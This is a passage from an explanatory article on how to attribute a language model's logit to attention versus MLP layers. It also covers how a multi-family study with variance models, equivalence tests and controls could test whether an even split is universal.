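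One could instead add up the credit that passes through each component, but this would count some credit more than once. In the invented example, if the neuron's output is divided in proportion to its inputs, 3.25 units pass through the head and 3 through the neuron, so attention's share is 3.25 / 6.25 = 52%. The 2.25 units that pass through both count twice, and in a deep model the same credit could count dozens of times. The result would therefore depend partly on the number of layers between a component and the output.

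### How the replacement value changes the result

Interventions are a useful check on all these methods, but their results depend on what the researcher puts in place of the original output. The effect is easiest to see with later layers and σ held fixed. Replacing an output c with another vector r then lowers the logit by

drop = DLA(c) − DLA(r)

If r is the component's average output, the drop is only the amount by which its contribution exceeds its average contribution.

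Suppose attention and the MLP layers each contribute 6 to a token's logit on one prompt. Over many prompts, attention contributes an average of 2 to that logit, and the MLP layers an average of 5. Replacing each contribution with zero gives direct effects of 6 each, a 50/50 split. Replacing each with its average gives 4 for attention and 1 for the MLP layers, an 80/20 split. Zero is the right baseline for finding what makes up the logit, while the average is better for finding what distinguishes this prompt from others.

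A component that adds the same amount on every prompt has a large effect under the first comparison and none under the second. Some of the disagreement between DLA and patching could therefore disappear if researchers subtracted the replacement's direct contribution before comparing the two. The remaining disagreement would come from later layers and the normalization.

Setting a component's output to zero can also give the rest of the model an unusual input, since the component may never output zero on real text. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their main tests, so they added the comparison with patching. An average output is usually closer to what later layers normally receive, but it depends on the prompts used to compute it.

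Van Breda and Acar show how much the results can differ. They tried three replacements for component outputs: an average over 1,000 equations, an average over versions of the same equation with a different operator, and the output on a version with a closely related operator ("cos" for "sin", "exp" for "log"). As a first check, they replaced the outputs of all encoder components at once, which should have made the model unable to choose the right operator. The table gives the percentage of equations on which the right operator was still among the model's top three choices.

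| Operator | Average over equations | Versions with other operators | Version with a related operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin | 0% | 24% | 70% |
| log | 12% | 54% | 33% |

When "cos" replaced "sin", the replacement outputs evidently still gave the decoder a lot of information about the right answer. Such an experiment would underestimate the importance of any component that carries the shared information.

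The choice of replacement also affected how many components seemed necessary. When van Breda and Acar searched for the smallest set that preserved the model's accuracy on "log", they found 50 components with the average over equations and 84 with the other operators. When the set had to preserve the logit instead, they found 47 with either replacement. They recommend the average, partly because it more often led to circuits that passed all their tests.

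Researchers also have to choose which part of a component to replace. In the main ablations of retrieval heads, they replaced each head's query with an average and left the rest of the head working. The question could then no longer affect where the head attended, but the head could still copy whatever it attended to. This test would hardly change the output of a head that writes nearly the same vector wherever it attends, although zeroing that output could have a large effect.

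## What would test whether a split is universal

A study could settle the question by measuring attention's share the same way across many model families and tasks. Existing open models would be enough, since DLA needs only one ordinary run of the model per prompt. The hard parts are choosing the models and tasks and interpreting the results correctly.

### The claim and the measure

Researchers would first publish the claim they intend to test, for example that attention's share lies between 0.40 and 0.60 in open transformers with 1 to 10 billion parameters, on tasks with one-token answers. At either end of that range, one type of layer contributes 1.5 times as much as the other. Another range could be just as reasonable, but the researchers have to choose it before they see any results, because almost any set of shares fits within some range.

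The main test would also use one fixed measure. The absolute share of a logit difference is a good candidate if each attention layer and each MLP layer counts as one part, since most transformers have as many attention layers as MLP layers.

A signed share would be riskier because it divides by a total that can be close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had this problem with a score that compares a circuit's output with the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit with 31 connections between components scored 0.267, while a larger circuit scored about 80. They found that such extreme scores usually come from dividing by a small total, not from especially bad circuits.

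### Choosing models and tasks

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Developers build models for research or commercial reasons, so the available models are not a fair sample of possible models. Researchers can still write down rules for which models to include and apply them to every open model family.

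A workable study might include twelve model families and fifteen tasks, with four families and five tasks held back for a final check. Each family should include models of several sizes. Some tasks should seem to favour attention, such as copying a name, and others should seem to favour MLP layers, such as comparing dates. Each task also needs several templates, or different wordings of the same question. If a model can't do a task, its split on that task means little, so the researchers should set a minimum accuracy in advance and report which model-task combinations they dropped.

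Random seeds are harder to cover. The largest public collection is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size with the originals. Two of the 410-million-parameter models were outliers in accuracy, and their loss jumped suddenly during training, so a single model may be a poor guide to its own architecture. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that differ in seed, but the team that trained them has not released them. A study of large models would therefore usually have only one seed and could not separate the seed's effect from the model family's.

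### A model of the variation

Suppose family f has share s on prompt p of task t. A simple model divides this share into five terms:

s(f, t, p) = μ + F(f) + T(t) + FT(f, t) + P(f, t, p)

Here μ is the overall mean, F and T are the effects of the family and the task, and FT is their interaction, the part specific to one family on one task. P is the remaining variation between prompts. Each effect averages zero, so its variance measures how much it changes the share.

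| Large variance | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Family | Some families rely more on attention than others on every task |
| Task | Some tasks draw more on attention than others in every family |
| Interaction | Families divide the work differently depending on the task |
| Prompt | The split changes from one prompt to the next within a task |

If the first three variances are all small, the split averaged over a task's prompts barely depends on the model or the task. If the prompt variance is large, the split would then be universal only on average, because it would still differ from prompt to prompt.

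*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies this kind of model to the scores that language models from seven providers gave to the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. The rest came from the choice of provider or from how a particular model handled a particular text, and a study with one provider could not have detected either.

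The basic model also needs to nest seeds and sizes within families, and templates within tasks. If every family receives the same prompts, a prompt that favours attention in one family may do so in all of them, so each prompt needs its own effect. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which compares search models, handles the same problem by giving each query an effect that is shared by all the models and nested within its dataset.

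### Why prompts and related models add little

Thousands of prompts can make a study look more precise than it is. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.04 for family, 0.10 for task, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.15 for prompts. With 8 families, 10 tasks and 1,000 prompts per combination, the variance of the estimated mean is

0.04²/8 + 0.10²/10 + 0.06²/80 + 0.15²/80,000 ≈ 0.00125

The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.035. Using ten times as many prompts would leave it at 0.035, because the last term is already negligible. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 0.027. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about using language models to label or grade text. Averaging over more items and prompt wordings reduces the variation they cause, but not the variation caused by the choice of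 model.

Related models add little for the same reason. In the number-comparison study by Bhardia and colleagues, the four Qwen models had similar circuits, which differed from those of the Llama and Gemma models. Averaging over models would give the most weight to the family that had released the most models. If attention's share were 0.50 in each Qwen model and 0.70 in the other two, the average over the six models would be 0.57, inside the margin, but the average over the three families would be 0.63, outside it.

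If n models in a family have a correlation of ρ between their shares, they carry about as much information about the overall mean as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. At ρ = 0.8, forty models in eight families of five are equivalent to about 9.5 independent ones.

Trott provides some evidence on how similar related models are. He tracked heads that attend to the previous token as Pythia models of four sizes were trained, with nine seeds per size. The strength of this attention rose along nearly the same curve in models that differed only in seed (mean correlation 0.99), and the curves were slightly less similar across model sizes (0.95). The layer in which the heads appeared varied more. These figures describe attention patterns, so the correlation between shares could be higher or lower.

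Different model families may also be related. For example, the research group EleutherAI trained both Pythia and GPT-Neo on The Pile. Researchers could group such families together or check whether the results change when they leave one out.

### How stable circuits are

Research on circuits gives some idea of how much prompts, templates and seeds could affect a split. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. It measures the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and finds that the standard deviation across prompts is often close to half the mean.

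They also tested how much this affects the circuits that automated searches find. They bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing 100 new datasets with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each one. The overlap between two circuits, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

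A split can be stable even when the circuit is not. A circuit search keeps only the connections with the highest scores, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection. A split adds up all the contributions without a cutoff. The searches also used approximations that added noise, whereas DLA is exact on each prompt. When Wu and colleagues improved the approximation, their circuits overlapped as much or more across samples. If attention's contribution had a standard deviation of half its mean, its average over 1,000 independent prompts would have a standard error of 1.6% of that mean. Bootstrapping is still worth adopting, but the threshold of 0.8 has no direct meaning for a split.

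Templates are a greater concern. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are", for example) in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to the template, and they overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, so the two results may not conflict. A study of splits should therefore sample templates as carefully as tasks, since 1,000 prompts from one template may all depend on the same quirk of wording.

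Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That definition could be useful for other purposes, but it would be circular here because sorting prompts by the components they use would remove some of the variation the study is supposed to measure.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across random seeds in small GPT-style models of 26 designs. They trained 50 versions of most designs and 5 of each GPT-2 small design. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another version. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, but this doesn't show whether the split is stable, because different contributions can add up to the same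 stream.

Bali and colleagues also found that heads were considerably more stable across seeds when they trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm that handles weight decay (the gradual shrinking of weights) separately. A study should therefore record how each model family was trained, where developers have published this.

Seed effects in small models may not carry over to large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first converge in their predictions and then diverge. Larger models later converge again, but the smallest do not. Estimates from the public Pythia models could therefore overstate the seed effect in models with billions of parameters.

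### Testing for an even split

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are incompatible with a share of exactly 0.50. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the split is even, because the study may be too small. Suppose three families have shares of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.52, which isn't significantly different from 0.50. But the 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.14 to 0.90, so the data are also compatible with an average split that is very uneven. In a very precise study, by contrast, 0.51 could differ significantly from 0.50 even though the difference hardly matters.

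Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the mean lies outside the margin and requires evidence against it. The researchers test two hypotheses, that the mean is 0.40 or lower and that it is 0.60 or higher. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the mean lies inside the margin. They reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the mean fits inside the margin.

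As an invented example, suppose eight independent families have a mean attention share of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.08. For eight values, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 1.895, and the 90% interval for the mean is

0.52 ± 1.895 × 0.08 / √8 = 0.52 ± 0.054

or about 0.47 to 0.57. This fits inside the margin, so the average split is even. A universal split requires more, because new families also have to fall inside the margin. The 90% prediction interval for one new family is

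0.52 ± 1.895 × 0.08 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.52 ± 0.161

or about 0.36 to 0.68, which extends beyond the margin on both sides. The average is even, but the split is not universal.

Adding families would not change this conclusion if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same. The interval for the mean would keep shrinking, but the prediction interval would shrink only to about 0.39 to 0.65. If the families' shares follow a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, about 23% of families lie outside the margin. With eight families and a mean of 0.52, the prediction interval would fit inside the margin only if the standard deviation were at most 0.04.

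Eight families also give a rough estimate of the spread. In the example, the 90% interval for the standard deviation is about 0.06 to 0.14. Even if the standard deviation were 0.06, nearly one family in ten would lie outside the margin.

The prediction interval covers a new family on the same tasks. To cover new tasks too, it must also include the task and interaction variances. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, the combined standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.10² + 0.06²) = 0.12. About 90% of new combinations of family and task would then lie within 0.20 of the mean. That range is twice as wide as the margin, so it would extend beyond the margin even if the mean were exactly 0.50.

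Researchers could test for a stable but uneven split in the same way, using a margin around another value, such as 0.70. They would have to choose that value in advance or estimate it from one set of families and test it on another.

### Controls

Testing untrained models would show whether the split depends on training. The Pythia collection includes every model at step 0, before training. If attention's absolute share is the same at step 0 as at the end of training, the architecture and the starting weights may be enough to explain it.

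A second control replaces the right and wrong answers with two unrelated tokens. Chlenski and colleagues did this with 256 pairs, such as "fun" and "new", when they compared models layer by layer. Agreement between models on the real answers rose in the second half of the network, while agreement on the unrelated pairs fell with depth. This suggests the agreement on the real answers was specific to the task. To apply this control to splits, researchers would compute attention's share for many unrelated pairs and compare it with the share for the real answers.

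Controls should not rely on a single random choice. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablates randomly chosen heads as a control, and repeats this with eight more seeds in models with about 1 billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, the control seemed to have a large effect, but that effect depended mostly on the seed. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

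The study also needs a noise ceiling, the highest agreement that measurement noise allows. Chlenski and colleagues estimated one by repeating their measurements. DLA gives the same result each time on the same prompt, apart from rounding, so the researchers would instead draw new prompts from the same templates. If a family's average share varies across these draws with a standard deviation of 0.03, noise accounts for part of the observed standard deviation of 0.08 between families. The true standard deviation would be about √(0.08² − 0.03²) = 0.074.

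Researchers should repeat the analysis with other definitions of the share, including the signed share, and with attention divided into heads. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting the effect of such choices next to the main estimate. Averaging results across definitions would produce a number that is hard to interpret.

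Finally, the researchers should measure each layer's total effect on a sample of prompts by replacing the layer's output with its average output. This could reveal that one type of layer matters far more than its direct share implies.

### Even splits without a shared mechanism

Attention and MLP layers could have equal absolute shares simply because their outputs are about the same length. For a direction chosen at random, a layer's average absolute contribution is proportional to the length of its output. If both types of layer produce vectors of equal length, the split is near 50/50 for almost any pair of tokens, including "fun" and "new". An even split could therefore appear in every model without showing how any of them produces an answer.

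A signed split can also come out even because contributions cancel within each type of layer or because the average combines tasks with opposite splits. An even average could hide a trend too. Wu and colleagues found that a few important connections supply a larger fraction of the total effect on the output when that effect is larger. If most of these connections lead from attention heads, attention's share could rise with the logit difference. Plotting the share against the logit difference would show this.

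Researchers would have to compare more than totals to look for a shared mechanism. They could check whether the contributions come from similar depths in different model families, and whether the heads draw on the same words in the prompt. A universal split would be a reason to look for a common mechanism, but the split could exist without one.

### What the results would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
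|---|---|
| The prediction interval for a new family on a new task fits inside the margin, and the reserved families and tasks do too | Confirms the claim for the stated population |
| The same, but unrelated tokens and untrained models give the same split | Confirms the figure, but output lengths may explain it |
| Family and interaction variances are small, task variance is large | Narrows the claim: each task has its own split, which holds across families |
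| Task and interaction variances are small, family variance is large | Narrows the claim: each family has its own split, which holds across tasks |
| The claim holds for only one definition of the share | Narrows the claim to that definition |
| The interval for the mean fits inside the margin, but families or tasks vary too much | Supports an even average and refutes a universal split |
| Precise measurements put some families or tasks clearly outside the margin | Refutes a claim about all of them |
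| The intervals are too wide to tell | Leaves the question open |

The final check on reserved families can pass even when a substantial share of families lie outside the margin. In the example where 23% do, all four reserved families would still fall inside it about 36% of the time, or 13% of the time if eight were reserved. The check mainly guards against choices that happened to suit the first set of families, so it can't replace the prediction interval.

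Refuting a universal split could take much less work than confirming one. Researchers could measure attention's share in GPT-2 small on the name task and the greater-than task, using the same definition of the share and several templates for each task. If the share were reliably 0.75 on one task and 0.25 on the other, a claim that the same split holds for both tasks in GPT-2 small would be false, whatever the results in other model families.
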